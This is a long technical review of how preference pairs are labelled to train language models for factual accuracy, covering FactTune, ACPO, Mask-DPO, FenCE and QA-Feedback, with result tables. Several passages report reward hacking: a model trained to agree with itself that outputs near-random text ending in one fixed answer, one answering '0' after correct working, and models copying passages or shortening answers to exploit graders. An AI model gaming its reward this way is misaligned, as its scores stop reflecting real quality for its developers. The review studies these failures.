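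| Supervised training only | 13.47 / 6.49 | 68.7% | 10.68 / 6.22 | 62.7% |
| Llama-2-Chat (human preferences) | 21.41 / 6.30 | 77.4% | 9.61 / 6.69 | 61.9% |
| DPO with fact-check labels | 19.32 / 2.76 | 88.0% | 13.29 / 2.97 | 80.9% |
| DPO with confidence labels | 11.74 / 3.51 | 78.3% | 12.94 / 5.26 | 70.6% |

In the first version, the model trained on confidence labels led the chat model by ten points on biographies. In the second, it led by one point and made little more than half as many correct claims as the chat model. Expected confidence did slightly better, at 79.7%. For Llama-1, the supervised model's share of correct claims in biographies rose from 57% in the first version to 70% in the second, which halved the apparent gain from fact-check labels. An experiment of this size can show that the labels help, but not by how much.

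Both kinds of label also improved a model that had already learned from human preferences, though the gains were smaller. When Tian and colleagues applied the method to Llama-2-Chat, accuracy on biographies rose from 77.4% to 82.1% with fact-check labels and to 79.5% with confidence labels, according to the 2024 figures. On medical questions, fact-check labels added about five points and the original confidence labels added less than one.

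### What people made of the answers

FactTune used FActScore both to label the fact-checked training pairs and to evaluate the models trained on them. Their scores would therefore have risen even if training had only taught them to exploit FActScore's mistakes. The confidence-trained models don't have this problem, because their labels didn't come from FActScore.

To test for it, Tian and colleagues hired people to check answers that Llama-1 gave before and after training on fact-check labels. Each person got an answer and the title of a Wikipedia article, then counted the facts in the answer and how many were wrong.

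| Answers and grader | Supervised model | After fact-check labels | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies, people | 58.2% | 84.6% | 26 points |
| Biographies, FActScore | 66.9% | 92.1% | 25 points |
| Medical, people | 66.2% | 83.8% | 18 points |
| Medical, FActScore | 53.4% | 80.6% | 27 points |

Human checks confirm that the improvement is real. On biographies, the human counts showed as large a gain as FActScore, although the human checkers were stricter throughout. On medical answers, about a third of FActScore's gain did not appear in the human counts. The gap could be mild overoptimisation, or it could be chance, since the check covered only 25 answers per model.

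The human check has other limits. The graders relied on Wikipedia, as FActScore does, so they would have missed any error that came from a gap in it. They didn't check Llama-2 or any model trained on confidence labels. The only further check on the confidence-trained models was by GPT-4, whose error counts closely tracked FActScore's. Nobody asked the graders which answer they preferred, and a person could agree that an answer has fewer mistakes and still like it less.

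Both kinds of label made the model's sentences plainer and more direct, and some biographies no longer put events in their natural order. GPT-4 judged the model trained on fact-check labels less conversational than the supervised model in 77.5% of 40 Llama-1 answers and 65.6% of 32 Llama-2 answers. Tian and colleagues later had GPT-4 pick the more fluent answer in 100 samples. It chose the model trained on fact-check labels over the supervised one 33% of the time, but chose the models trained on confidence labels 75% to 80% of the time.

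In the sample biographies, the trained models corrected some errors but still made others. The supervised Llama-1 model wrote that the Indian businessman Mukesh Ambani was born in Mumbai, and after training on either kind of label it correctly gave his birthplace as Aden, Yemen. But the model trained on fact-check labels wrote that Greta Gerwig had an Oscar nomination for best actress for *Lady Bird*, a film she directed and doesn't appear in. The model trained on confidence labels dated the film to 2012, five years too early.

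### How much the grouping step matters

Word matching beat GPT-3.5 matching by 84% to 79% on biographies and by half a point on medical questions. It also did better on both tasks when Tian and colleagues replaced the largest group's share with entropy, which measures how spread out the answers are.

The evidence is weaker than four wins out of four suggests. The model trained with GPT-3.5 matching wrote more correct claims per biography (13.7 against 12.2) but also more incorrect ones (4.2 against 2.6). These runs used 12 sampled answers per question instead of the usual 20. If they used Llama-1, as the ablations in the 2024 version did, then the same word-matching method scored 78% in the main experiment, which used more samples. The two runs of that method would then differ by six points, which makes the five-point difference between methods hard to interpret. The 2024 version doesn't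 include the comparison.

A simpler way of finding the claims did clearly worse. It picked out names and similar phrases in the answer without GPT-3.5, then had the model refill each one 20 times. In the 2024 version, 74.2% of claims in biographies were correct with this method, compared with 81.9% with full claims and questions.

### Asking the model whether a claim is true

In *Self-Alignment for Factuality*, Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2024) tried to use a model's knowledge more directly. They show the model a question with the claim as a proposed answer, and ask whether the answer is true or false. The claim's score is the probability the model assigns to "true". Unlike FactTune's confidence, this score depends on what the claim says, so 1951 and 1955 can get different scores.

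Zhang and colleagues compared this labeller with their own rerun of FactTune's confidence method on biographies. They also tested a version in which the model was first trained on the true-or-false task with about 82,000 prompts.

| Labels used for DPO | Llama-1: correct / incorrect claims | Llama-1: share correct | Llama-2: correct / incorrect claims | Llama-2: share correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
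| None | 7.70 / 16.92 | 30.7% | 8.84 / 12.65 | 40.5% |
| FactTune confidence | 10.98 / 21.33 | 30.9% | 12.64 / 16.16 | 42.7% |
| True or false | 6.21 / 13.19 | 31.3% | 8.46 / 11.17 | 42.7% |
| True or false, after practice | 8.54 / 13.49 | 38.3% | 12.12 / 14.44 | 46.5% |

In this rerun, FactTune's confidence labels mostly made the biographies longer. Llama-1 gained three correct claims and four incorrect ones. Zhang and colleagues caution that they had far fewer training prompts than Tian and colleagues, which may explain the difference. Even so, the result shows that confidence labels don't reliably produce the short, careful biographies of the original experiment.

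Asking the model without the practice was no better. Nearly all the improvement came from the practice, which used questions with known answers to teach the model when to say "true". So the most accurate of the three confidence labellers relied on correct answers from outside the model, although not on anything specific to biographies.

*Calibrating Long-form Generations from Large Language Models*, a 2024 study, found that agreement between a model's answers predicted accuracy on factual questions better than the model's self-evaluation did. This doesn't conflict much with Zhang and colleagues' experiment, because the two signals performed equally well there until the extra training.

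### Agreement across whole answers

Because of that finding, Chen and colleagues based their labeller on agreement among a model's answers. Their method, Atomic Consistency Preference Optimization (ACPO), doesn't need GPT-3.5, a reference source or follow-up questions.

1. The model writes 30 answers to the same question.
2. A program splits the answers into sentences and treats each sentence as one claim.
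3. A small language model converts each sentence into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and a clustering program groups sentences whose numbers are close.
4. A sentence scores +1 if its group contains at least two sentences and −1 if it stands alone.
5. The answer with the highest total becomes the chosen one, and the answer with the lowest total becomes the rejected one.

In principle, this fixes FactTune's failure to take the claim into account. If most of the answers give 1955 and one gives 1951, the answer with 1951 should lose a point. In practice, the clustering would have to separate two sentences that differ by a single digit, which would be difficult for a small model that groups sentences by general meaning.

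ACPO adds up points where FactTune takes an average, and this makes length matter. If an answer has *k* sentences and a share *q* of them have a match, then

$$\text{score} = kq - k(1-q) = k(2q - 1)$$

With *q* = 0.7, a ten-sentence answer scores 4 and a 20-sentence one scores 8. With *q* = 0.4, they score −2 and −4. So the labeller tends to favour long answers from a model that mostly repeats itself and short answers from one that doesn't. Chen and colleagues saw both patterns. Chosen answers were about 5% longer than rejected ones for Meta's 8-billion-parameter Llama-3 and about 6% shorter for Microsoft's smaller Phi-3. Before training, Phi-3's answers averaged −5.6 on a biography test.

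The training set had one preference pair for each of 2,097 questions from LongFact, a collection of prompts that ask for detailed factual answers. The main comparison was with FactAlign, which learns from an external fact checker's verdicts. The evaluation metric was FActScore. Each table cell gives the factual precision, then an estimate of the number of supported claims per answer, calculated by multiplying the precision by the average number of claims.

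| Training | Llama-3, LongFact | Llama-3, biographies | Phi-3, LongFact | Phi-3, biographies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79.8% / 97 | 55.9% / 34 | 78.0% / 70 | 41.7% / 37 |
| FactAlign | 83.3% / 100 | 57.1% / 32 | 81.2% / 92 | 47.1% / 48 |
| ACPO | 82.1% / 118 | 58.0% / 39 | 84.6% / 60 | 51.8% / 35 |

ACPO had higher precision than FactAlign in three of the four tests, and its average lead across all four was 1.95 points. That is impressive for a method with no outside source of truth, but part of the lead came from how the answers were generated. ACPO's models always wrote their most probable answer, while the others sampled with some randomness. When all the models wrote their most probable answer, the average lead fell to 1.2 points.

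For Llama-3, ACPO improved both precision and detail level. For Phi-3, it raised precision but shortened the answers, which ended up with fewer supported claims than the untrained model's. The shorter length can't fully explain the higher precision, so agreement evidently carries information about truth beyond what length provides. In a separate test, Chen and colleagues always marked the shortest of Phi-3's answers as chosen, and the resulting biographies shrank to about 11 claims each, but precision rose only from 41.7% to 42.8%.

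Without the penalty for unmatched sentences, Phi-3's biographies grew to about 100 claims and precision was 46.9%, five points lower than with the full method. Making 25 pairs per question from the five best and five worst answers gave 49.4% precision, also lower than using only the best and worst. This fits the earlier arithmetic on minimum gaps, in which a few clear pairs can be more useful than many close ones.

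Once the answers exist, ACPO builds the pairs in 3.3 seconds per question, compared with about 23 minutes when GPT-4 extracts and checks the claims. Chen and colleagues didn't compare ACPO with FactTune, because FactTune would have needed about two million GPT-3.5 calls on the same questions. It is therefore still unclear whether ACPO's labels are better than FactTune's.

### When a model is consistently wrong

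All of these methods rely on a model's errors varying more than its correct answers do. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, explain when that holds. A model asked which protein the cancer drug sotorasib targets may sometimes name the right variant and sometimes a similar wrong one. Resampling exposes such arbitrary errors, which they call confabulations, but not errors the model learned from its training data, such as common misconceptions, because the model repeats those every time.

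The claim that a refrigerator keeps bread fresh could easily be an error of this kind. Suppose that 27 of a model's 30 answers recommend the refrigerator, one correctly warns that it speeds up staling, and two don't mention it. ACPO would add a point for the false sentence and subtract one for the true sentence. FactTune's confidence labelling would involve asking the model repeatedly how refrigeration affects bread. The replies would be nearly identical, so an answer that mentioned the subject would score well whether it recommended the refrigerator or warned against it.

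Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, measured how common these errors are. They asked models short science and trivia questions and called an error self-consistent if 15 further samples all gave the same wrong answer. They also tested how well disagreement between samples separated right answers from wrong ones, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Across four models, the scores were 0.82 to 0.92 for errors that varied and 0.36 to 0.54 for self-consistent ones.

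The low score is almost guaranteed, since these errors were selected for their lack of disagreement. More worryingly, larger models in the Qwen and Llama families, which ranged from 1 billion to 72 billion parameters, made far fewer inconsistent errors but just as many self-consistent ones, or slightly more. If this also holds for long answers, a larger share of a better model's remaining errors will be ones that confidence labels can't catch.

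Repeatedly training a model with a direct reward for agreeing with itself can make it less accurate. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) had a model solve each maths problem 32 times and rewarded it for matching its own most common answer. At first, this worked about as well as training on the true answers. On the hardest of three problem sets, accuracy peaked after roughly 400 to 600 steps and then collapsed, while the reward rose sharply. The model had started to write near-random text followed by the same final answer to almost every problem.

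This is an extreme case of overoptimisation, since giving the same answer to every question guarantees perfect agreement. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026), a model trained this way on science problems learned to answer "0" every time. In one case, it correctly worked out that a solution needed 68.4 grams of sugar, then gave 0 as its final answer.

DPO on a fixed set of pairs is safer, because the pairs are labelled before training starts and the model can't be rewarded later for agreeing with itself. The danger returns if developers use the trained model to make new pairs. Chen and colleagues tried one such second round with Phi-3. The average consistency score of its biographies rose from 1.3 to 2.3, but precision fell from 51.8% to 48.2%. They suspect overfitting, since the first round had already gone through the same pairs 25 times. The second-round biographies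 were also longer and contained slightly more supported claims, so the result was very different from the collapse in maths.

*Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) reports that researchers still disagree about when this kind of training works. The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) describes newer safeguards, including one that intervenes when correct answers start to disappear from the vote. These safeguards reduce the problem, but the reward still comes from the model's own answers. Shafayat and colleagues recommend the simpler precaution of keeping a small set of problems with known answers and stopping training when accuracy on them peaks.

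Another option is to ask a different model. Tan and colleagues looked at questions on which Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error, and found that Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of them. So a labeller that asked a second model FactTune's 20 questions, and compared the replies with the claim itself, should catch many errors that the first model can't. FactTune's Llama-2 runs did part of this by taking their confidence from Llama-1. But those two models are closely related, and Tan and colleagues got their best results from a larger model in a different family.

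## Classifiers for single faults: the QA-Feedback experiment

A person with the right source can spot an error that a model makes every time, even though the model's confidence doesn't reveal it. To build QA-Feedback, Wu and colleagues had people mark such errors so that small classifiers could learn to find them in new answers. The dataset dates from 2023, and its answers come from T5-large, a model far weaker than current ones. It's still useful because the same workers marked specific faults and also chose between whole answers, so researchers can compare how well software learns each kind of judgement.

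### What the workers marked

The questions come from ASQA, a collection of factual questions with more than one reasonable reading. One asks when the French joined the American Revolution. France began sending secret supplies in 1775 but did not sign a treaty until 1778, so a good answer has to explain both. Each question comes with Wikipedia passages that contain the relevant facts, and the human-written answers average about 65 words.

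There are 3,853 training questions, 500 for development and 948 for testing. Wu and colleagues used 1,000 of the training questions to teach T5-large the task from human-written answers. The model then answered the remaining 2,853 and the development questions, and 15 workers who had passed a qualification test marked three faults in those answers:

- irrelevance, which also covered repetition and incoherence, in any part of a sentence between commas or semicolons
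- factual error, meaning a sentence that the passages contradict or don't support
- incompleteness, meaning that the whole answer leaves out something important from the passages

Workers didn't check the facts in text they had already marked as irrelevant, so a statement that is both irrelevant and factually wrong counts only as irrelevant. This is partly why 76% of the marked errors are irrelevance errors. Three quarters of the answers were incomplete.

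Two workers marked the same 300 answers. They seldom agreed on exactly where an error began and ended, but they agreed 83% of the time on whether part of a sentence was irrelevant, 92% of the time on whether a sentence had a factual error, and 85% of the time on whether an answer was complete. In a separate task, workers compared four answers to each question in pairs and chose the better answer overall in each pair.

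### Four models and their accuracy

Wu and colleagues trained four models based on Longformer, a small language model designed for long inputs. Two are attribute classifiers, one for irrelevance and one for factual error. Only the factual-error classifier has access to the passages. The other two compare whole answers, one on completeness and one on overall preference.

The last column gives the accuracy of always guessing the more common verdict or, when comparing two answers, of flipping a coin. For the classifiers, these figures are based on the assumption that errors are as common in the development data as in the training data.

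| Model | What it judges | Accuracy | Accuracy of guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance | Part of a sentence | 69.6% | about 52% |
| Factual error | A sentence | 77.8% | about 68% |
| Completeness | Two answers | 70.9% | 50% |
| Overall preference | Two answers | 57.2% | 50% |

The factual classifier has the highest accuracy, but it beats guessing by only 10 points, compared with about 18 for the relevance classifier. Most sentences have no factual error, so a program that never reported one would still have fairly high accuracy. The factual classifier's F1 on sentences with errors is 67.5. Together with its accuracy, this implies that it detects about 72% of the errors and that more than a third of the sentences it flags have no factual error.

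These figures also don't measure how often the classifier would label a pair correctly. Suppose one answer has four correct sentences and another has three correct and one wrong. If the classifier's mistakes are independent, it ranks the pair correctly 52% of the time, ties it 30% of the time and reverses it 18% of the time. If ties are discarded, about three in four of the remaining labels are correct.

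The completeness and preference models look easier to compare, since both choose between two answers, but they learned from different kinds of labels. The preference labels were workers' direct choices. For completeness, a program matched each worker's corrected answer to sentences in the passages, did the same for four new answers from T5-large, and used the overlap to decide which of the new answers was more complete. Wu and colleagues took the gap between 70.9% for completeness and 57.2% for preference as support for their view that overall quality is more ambiguous than a specific fault. They may well be right, but the difference in labels could also have contributed to the gap.

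A rule like that is more regular than human choice, so it is probably easier to learn. If the test pairs came from the same program, as seems likely, the 70.9% partly measures how well one program reproduces another's output. The preference model had 14,981 training pairs against 6,821 for the completeness model, so lack of data doesn't explain its poor result. The workers agreed less when comparing answers overall than when marking faults, and some of the preference model's errors may reflect that disagreement.

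### From rewards to pair labels

Wu and colleagues didn't use these models to label pairs. They used them as rewards for training T5-large by reinforcement learning. Each part of a sentence earned +1 if the relevance classifier found no error and −1 if it found one. Each sentence earned +1 or −1 from the factual classifier in the same way, and the completeness model added one score at the end. Leaving aside the penalty for drifting from the starting model, an answer's total reward was

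$$R(y) = 0.3\sum_{i} r_{\text{rel}}(i) + 0.5\sum_{j} r_{\text{fact}}(j) + 0.3\, r_{\text{comp}}(y)$$

where *i* runs over the parts of sentences and *j* over the sentences. The same outputs can label preference pairs, but a developer first has to decide whether to add up the verdicts or average them.

In a hypothetical case, the factual classifier is used alone and its verdicts are all correct. Answer A has four correct sentences and no wrong ones, and Answer B has eight correct and two wrong.

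| Rule | Answer A | Answer B | Chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 4 | 8 − 2 = 6 | B |
| Mean | 4/4 = 1.0 | 6/10 = 0.6 | A |

Even though the classifier has made no mistakes, the label depends on whether the sentence scores are summed or averaged. Answer B's score is equivalent to answer A's with six more sentences added, four of them correct. Extra sentences raise the sum if more than half of them are correct. They raise the mean only if they are more accurate than the answer already is, and A's mean is already perfect, so no extra sentences can raise it.

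Liu and Wang (2026), in *Think Through Uncertainty*, use a rule in between. They give a model one point for each correct claim and subtract 0.6 for every claim, correct or not, so extra claims raise the score only if more than 60% of them are correct. If we treat each sentence as a claim, A scores 4 − 4 × 0.6 = 1.6 and B scores 8 − 10 × 0.6 = 2.0, so B still scores higher. A would score higher if the deduction were above two thirds, the share of B's six extra sentences that are correct. Liu and Wang added the deduction because a model can otherwise raise its total by making a large number of claims, many of them wrong.

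The mean tends to be higher for short answers, as does factual precision. According to *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, a model trained with DPO can exploit this by writing much shorter answers.

Wu and colleagues summed the classifiers' scores in training but reported the share of text without errors. Unlike their main scores, the sums rewarded length, so the relevance classifier was needed to keep answers from getting longer.

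### What the rewards did to the answers

The main comparison was with a version of T5-large that Wu and colleagues trained by reinforcement learning on the preference model's score. Workers compared the two models' answers to 200 test questions.

| Judgement | Separate rewards better | Tie | Preference reward better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 19.5% | 71.0% | 9.5% |
| Overall quality | 30.5% | 45.0% | 24.5% |

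The lead on completeness, 39 wins to 19, is fairly convincing, but the lead on overall quality, 61 to 49, could easily be chance. Still, the preference reward did not come out ahead on overall quality, even though it had the advantage of training labels that came from the same kind of judgement.

The workers also marked errors in the answers. Both kinds of training reduced factual errors, and the separate rewards reduced them more. The preference reward made irrelevance and repetition worse than before training, while the separate rewards left them about the same or slightly better. The separate rewards also produced more factual and complete answers than ordinary training on human-written answers to all 3,853 questions. Writing each of those answers takes about 15 minutes, compared with 6 minutes for marking faults.

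Wu and colleagues then removed one reward at a time. The scores here come from the reward models themselves and cover the development questions. Length is measured in tokens, the words and word fragments that a model processes.

| Rewards used | Text without irrelevance | Sentences without factual error | Completeness score | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 51.6% | 82.5% | 0.27 | 102 |
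| Without relevance | 24.9% | 77.1% | 0.74 | 179 |
| Without factual error | 71.6% | 64.0% | −0.18 | 78 |
| Without completeness | 56.5% | 79.9% | 0.12 | 94 |

Without the relevance reward, answers grew by three quarters because the model had learned to copy large parts of the passages. They might have grown further without the experiment's 200-token cap. Without the factual reward, the model tended to answer without consulting the passages, and it made up more facts.

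Smaller changes to the weights had similar effects. When Wu and colleagues lowered the relevance weight from 0.4 to 0.2, the average answer grew from 75 to 110 tokens, and the share of sentences without factual errors rose from 76% to 86%. A developer who used these classifiers to label pairs would also have to choose weights, which would determine whether concise or detailed answers tend to win.

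The classifiers' mistakes could also push a model in a particular direction. Wu and colleagues looked at 20 of the factual classifier's mistakes and found that many involved sentences that heavily reworded the passages. Copying is safer because a copied sentence is supported and easy for the classifier to label correctly. The relevance classifier's mistakes were nearly all about background information, where even people find it hard to say what belongs in an answer.

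Making a classifier more accurate might not fix this. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF*, trained T5 models on QA-Feedback with reward models of varying accuracy, and the moderately accurate ones gave better results than the most accurate. They suggest that the most accurate ones cause overfitting. But they measured the results with other reward models, which were only as accurate as Wu and colleagues' originals. Those models misjudge more than one sentence in five, and no person checked the answers, so the evidence for such a surprising conclusion is weak.

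### Adding classifier scores to human pairs

*Beyond One-Preference-Fits-All Alignment* used the same classifiers in a version of DPO for several goals at once, called multi-objective DPO. People still decide which answer is chosen. The classifier scores change how hard the training pushes on each pair:

$$\text{loss} = -\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\left[\log \sigma\left(\frac{\beta\,[g(y_w)-g(y_l)] - (1-\lambda)\,[s(y_w)-s(y_l)]}{\lambda}\right)\right]$$

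Here *g* measures how much more likely an answer has become since training began, as in ordinary DPO, and *s* is the classifier's score for the answer. The weight λ, between 0 and 1, sets the importance of the human preference, and 1 − λ sets the importance of the classifier. With λ = 1, the formula reduces to ordinary DPO. The margin is the part with the classifier scores.

Suppose λ is 0.5 and the scores are the sums from the earlier example, 4 for answer A and 6 for answer B. If a person chose B, which matches the classifier's ranking, the expression inside σ starts at −2. The loss is high, and the correction is proportional to 1 − σ(−2) = 0.88. If the person chose A, the expression starts at +2 and the correction is proportional to only 0.12. The correction is therefore about seven times as large when the person's choice matches the classifier's ranking.

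With means instead of sums, the classifier would favour A by 0.4. The correction would be 0.60 if the person chose A and 0.40 if they chose B. So the choice between sum and mean affects the correction even when a person supplies the label.

The method can also work without human preferences. The researchers replaced the human labels with coin flips and put all three of Wu and colleagues' models in the margin. Since the labels favour neither answer on average, training settles where the gap in β*g* between two answers matches the gap in their classifier scores. This avoids a weakness of ordinary DPO, which counts a narrow win the same as a wide one.

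In the main experiments, the researchers started from a 7-billion-parameter Llama model and combined human preferences with either one classifier or the completeness model at a time. At similar distances from the starting model, multi-objective DPO consistently gave better trade-offs between the two goals than reinforcement learning. Multi-objective DPO took 9.4 hours of GPU time per model, while reinforcement learning took 34.

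However, the researchers measured success with the same reward models they had trained on, and no people judged the answers. When the weight on factual accuracy or completeness was high, some models learned to copy the passages to avoid errors or omissions. Copying raises both scores, so in an experiment with three goals the researchers replaced completeness with human preference. Neither the factual classifier nor the completeness model penalises a copied passage, even if it answers the question poorly.

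### Sentence verdicts inside the pair

Multi-objective DPO still raises or lowers the probability of a whole answer, which wastes information if a classifier has already identified the bad sentences. *Mask-DPO* (Gu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) changes the loss so that training ignores the false sentences in the chosen answer and the true ones in the rejected answer.

The log-probability of an answer is the sum of the log-probabilities of its sentences, each given the text before it. Ordinary DPO uses the full sum. Mask-DPO keeps only some of the terms:

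$$M_w = \sum_{i\,\in\,\text{correct}} g(s_i^w), \qquad M_l = \sum_{j\,\in\,\text{incorrect}} g(s_j^l), \qquad \text{loss} = -\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\big[\log\sigma\big(\beta\,(M_w - M_l)\big)\big]$$

The first sum covers sentences from the chosen answer, and the second covers sentences from the rejected one. If the shorter answer about stale bread is chosen, Mask-DPO lowers the probability of only the last sentence in the longer answer, which recommends the refrigerator. That sentence also correctly says that freezing nearly stops bread from going stale, so Mask-DPO still penalises one true claim.

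The verdicts come from ANAH-v2, a 7-billion-parameter classifier that judges one sentence at a time against a reference document. To build it, Gu, Ji and colleagues (*ANAH-v2*, 2024) started with *ANAH* (2024), a set of about 12,000 sentence labels that people had made with software help. They trained a classifier on those labels, used it to label answers from more models, trained a second classifier on the larger set, and repeated the process with new topics. The final set had about 822,000 sentences.

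ANAH-v2 matched the original labels on 89.6% of test sentences, compared with 87.0% for GPT-4. These labels aren't fully independent human judgements, because GPT-4 drafted them and people tended to leave the drafts unchanged. ANAH-v2 also counts a sentence with no factual content as free of error, so a model could raise its score by adding such sentences.

Mask-DPO used Llama-3.1-8B to generate several answers to each of 8,046 questions. It then applied the mean rule, choosing the answer with the highest share of correct sentences and rejecting the one with the lowest. The test questions covered topics that weren't in the training data.

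| Training | Test questions, ANAH-v2 | Test questions, FActScore | Biographies, FActScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.2% | 19.4% | 30.3% |
| FactTune | 56.8% | 22.7% | 38.0% |
| DPO with ANAH-v2 labels | 68.4% | 23.4% | not tested |
| Mask-DPO | 77.5% | 25.6% | 39.4% |

The gains are much smaller when measured by FActScore, which is the fairer test because ANAH-v2 supplied the training labels. Masking adds 9 points according to ANAH-v2 but only 2 according to FActScore. Masking still seems to work as intended. By ANAH-v2's count, it left the model with 23% more correct sentences and 22% fewer incorrect ones than unmasked DPO, as expected if unmasked DPO had been suppressing true sentences in rejected answers.

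On biographies, Mask-DPO scored just 1.4 points higher than FactTune, and its model wrote less. That model gave nearly five fewer correct claims per biography than the untrained version, while FactTune's gave about one fewer. So masking doesn't prevent the loss of true detail, perhaps because the mean rule still determines which answers are compared.

Gu and colleagues also tested where the answers in the pairs should come from. Training on the model's own answers gave the 77.5% result, while training on pairs written by a different model gave 59.4%. In a third test, Llama-3.1 had a reference document while writing the chosen answers but not the rejected ones. This should have made the chosen answers more accurate, but the trained model scored 39.4%, which is worse than the untrained model. It also wrote more than twice as many sentences, and most of them were wrong. The labels may have been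 excellent, but the model seems to have learned to write as though it still had the document.

*FactAlign* uses sentence verdicts without pairing sentences. Its training method, an extension of Kahneman-Tversky optimisation, needs only a good or bad label for each item. A sentence counts as good if the fact checker supports every claim in it. Whole answers get a separate label based on F1@K with *K* set to 100, which rewards answers for making many claims.

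With a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model, the number of claims per answer rose from 67 to 135, and precision rose from 77.4% to 79.6%. Mask-DPO's answers got shorter and FactAlign's got longer, although both methods train on verdicts about individual sentences. Much of this difference probably comes from their rules for scoring whole answers, which have opposite effects on length.

### A critic that repairs the answers

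Masking keeps a model from learning from a false sentence in the chosen answer. Another option is to fix the sentence before training. Xie, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Model Factuality with Fine-grained Critique-based Evaluator*, trained a claim checker called FenCE that explains its verdicts, and used the explanations to revise answers.

FenCE started as an 8-billion-parameter Llama-3 model. Its training data came from public datasets in which people had judged whether a document supports a claim. A larger Llama-3 model wrote an explanation and a verdict for each claim, and Xie and colleagues kept the explanation only if the verdict matched the human one. They also used a search engine, Wikipedia and Google's Knowledge Graph to find more documents about the claims, and kept only those that led to the human verdict. They manually checked 45 explanations and 45 sets of documents,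 and found 43 and 44 of them accurate, respectively.

FenCE scored an average balanced accuracy of 74.7% on LLM-AggreFact, a collection of human-labelled claims, up from 66.4% for the model it was built from and close to GPT-4's 75.3%. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of supported claims that a checker accepts and the share of unsupported claims that it rejects, so guessing scores 50%. FenCE scored 86.9% on one set of long-form answers but only 60.3% on ExpertQA, which contains answers to specialists' questions. None of the other checkers in the comparison did better on ExpertQA.

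To make preference pairs, the method works through an answer one passage at a time.

1. A language model splits the passage into claims, and FenCE checks each one against documents from the three search tools.
2. For each claim without support, the model that wrote the answer has to say whether the claim is true, false or unknown to it.
3. If the reply is "unknown", the model deletes the claim. Otherwise it corrects the claim with the help of FenCE's explanation.
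4. The model continues writing from the revised passage.

FenCE then scores the original and revised answers by their share of correct claims. The best few become chosen answers, each paired with lower-scoring ones. Claims unfamiliar to the model are deleted because earlier research found that training on such claims can make it more likely to make things up.

Xie and colleagues trained Llama-3 8B on 400 biography prompts and tested it on 100 others. They also tested simpler versions, which show how much each part contributes.

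| Training | Correct / incorrect claims | Share correct |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17.8 / 17.2 | 51.0% |
| FactTune, with Llama-3 as the checker | 18.8 / 13.3 | 58.5% |
| FactTune, with FenCE as the checker | 20.1 / 12.9 | 60.9% |
| FenCE, with every false claim corrected | 20.0 / 11.1 | 64.4% |
| FenCE, with unfamiliar claims deleted | 20.4 / 10.8 | 65.4% |

Half of the 14-point gain comes from ordinary FactTune with a weaker checker. Replacing the checker with FenCE adds 2.4 points, less than the 3.5 points added by revising the answers. Deleting unfamiliar claims instead of correcting them adds one more point, which is a small difference on a test of 100 prompts.

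Unlike Mask-DPO, this method reduced errors while slightly increasing the number of correct claims. After training, the model wrote less about obscure people and more about famous ones, and it refused more often to write about the most obscure people. Refusing is sensible if the model knows almost nothing about the person, though a reader who wanted a biography might disagree.

The evaluation used the same three search tools as the training, so a gap in those sources could affect both.

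More rounds of revision kept making the chosen answers more accurate, but the trained model stopped improving after the third round. Mask-DPO also found that more accurate chosen answers do not always train a better model, since chosen answers written with a document's help made its model worse.

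## Reward models and AI judges as labellers: from RLAIF and UltraFeedback to current tests

Wu and colleagues' preference reward model picked the better of two answers only 57% of the time. Newer reward models are much larger, are trained on far more comparisons, and are a standard way to label preference pairs. AI judges are easier to set up because they need no special training. But both label pairs by overall quality, which mixes accuracy with everything else that makes an answer look good.

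### Choosing the best and worst answers

*Finding the Sweet Spot* (Xiao, Ye and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual way to build preference pairs. A reward model scores several self-generated answers to each question, often five. The highest-scoring answer becomes the chosen one and the lowest-scoring becomes the rejected one.

Every score contains some error, and picking the extremes also picks the largest errors. Suppose a reward model scores five answers about stale bread on a ten-point scale:

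| Answer | True quality | Error | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | −1 | 7 |
| B | 6 | +2 | 8 |
| C | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| D | 4 | −2 | 2 |
| E | 3 | +1 | 4 |

B becomes the chosen answer and D the rejected one. The label is correct, but these two answers have the largest scoring errors of the five. B's score is six points higher than D's when the real gap is two, and A, the best answer, isn't in the pair.

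If the errors vary as much as true quality does and are independent of it, about half of the highest-scoring answer's lead over the average answer is error. The labels can still be good. Under the same assumptions, with normally distributed scores, the reward model ranks two random answers correctly 75% of the time, and the highest- and lowest-scoring of five about 92% of the time. But if the errors come entirely from length, so that longer answers score higher whatever their quality, the same calculation shows that the chosen answer is the longer one in about 92% of pairs. DPO can then train the model to write longer answers as easily as better ones.

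Sampling more answers to a question tends to widen the gap between the best and the worst. Xiao and colleagues sampled between 5 and 200 answers per question with four models based on Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B. Pairing the best and worst of a larger sample gave no consistent gain and often made the trained model worse. They tested the trained models on AlpacaEval 2, where an AI judge compares a model's answers to 805 general requests with those of a reference model.

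With 200 answers per question, they then compared 21 ways of choosing the pair. The best results came from pairing a top answer with one about two standard deviations below the average score, rather than with the lowest-scoring one. For one Llama model, pairing answers two standard deviations above and below the average gave a length-adjusted win rate of 48.2%, about three points more than the usual recipe. When the rejected answer was one standard deviation above average, the win rate was 34.6%. A simple approximation also worked, which was to pair the highest-scoring of all the answers with the lowest-scoring of a random five.

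Xiao and colleagues suspect that the model overfits when the rejected answer is the worst of a large sample. The worst of 200 answers may often be so plainly broken that the model learns little from the comparison. It seems better to put more of the effort into getting a good chosen answer. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) argues that DPO cannot directly make excellent answers more likely if none of the pairs contains one. Pukdee and Balcan (2026), in *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data*, analysed a related problem, training another reward model on such pairs. Larger samples widen the gap within each pair but leave the comparisons less connected to each other, which makes it harder to place all the answers on one scale.

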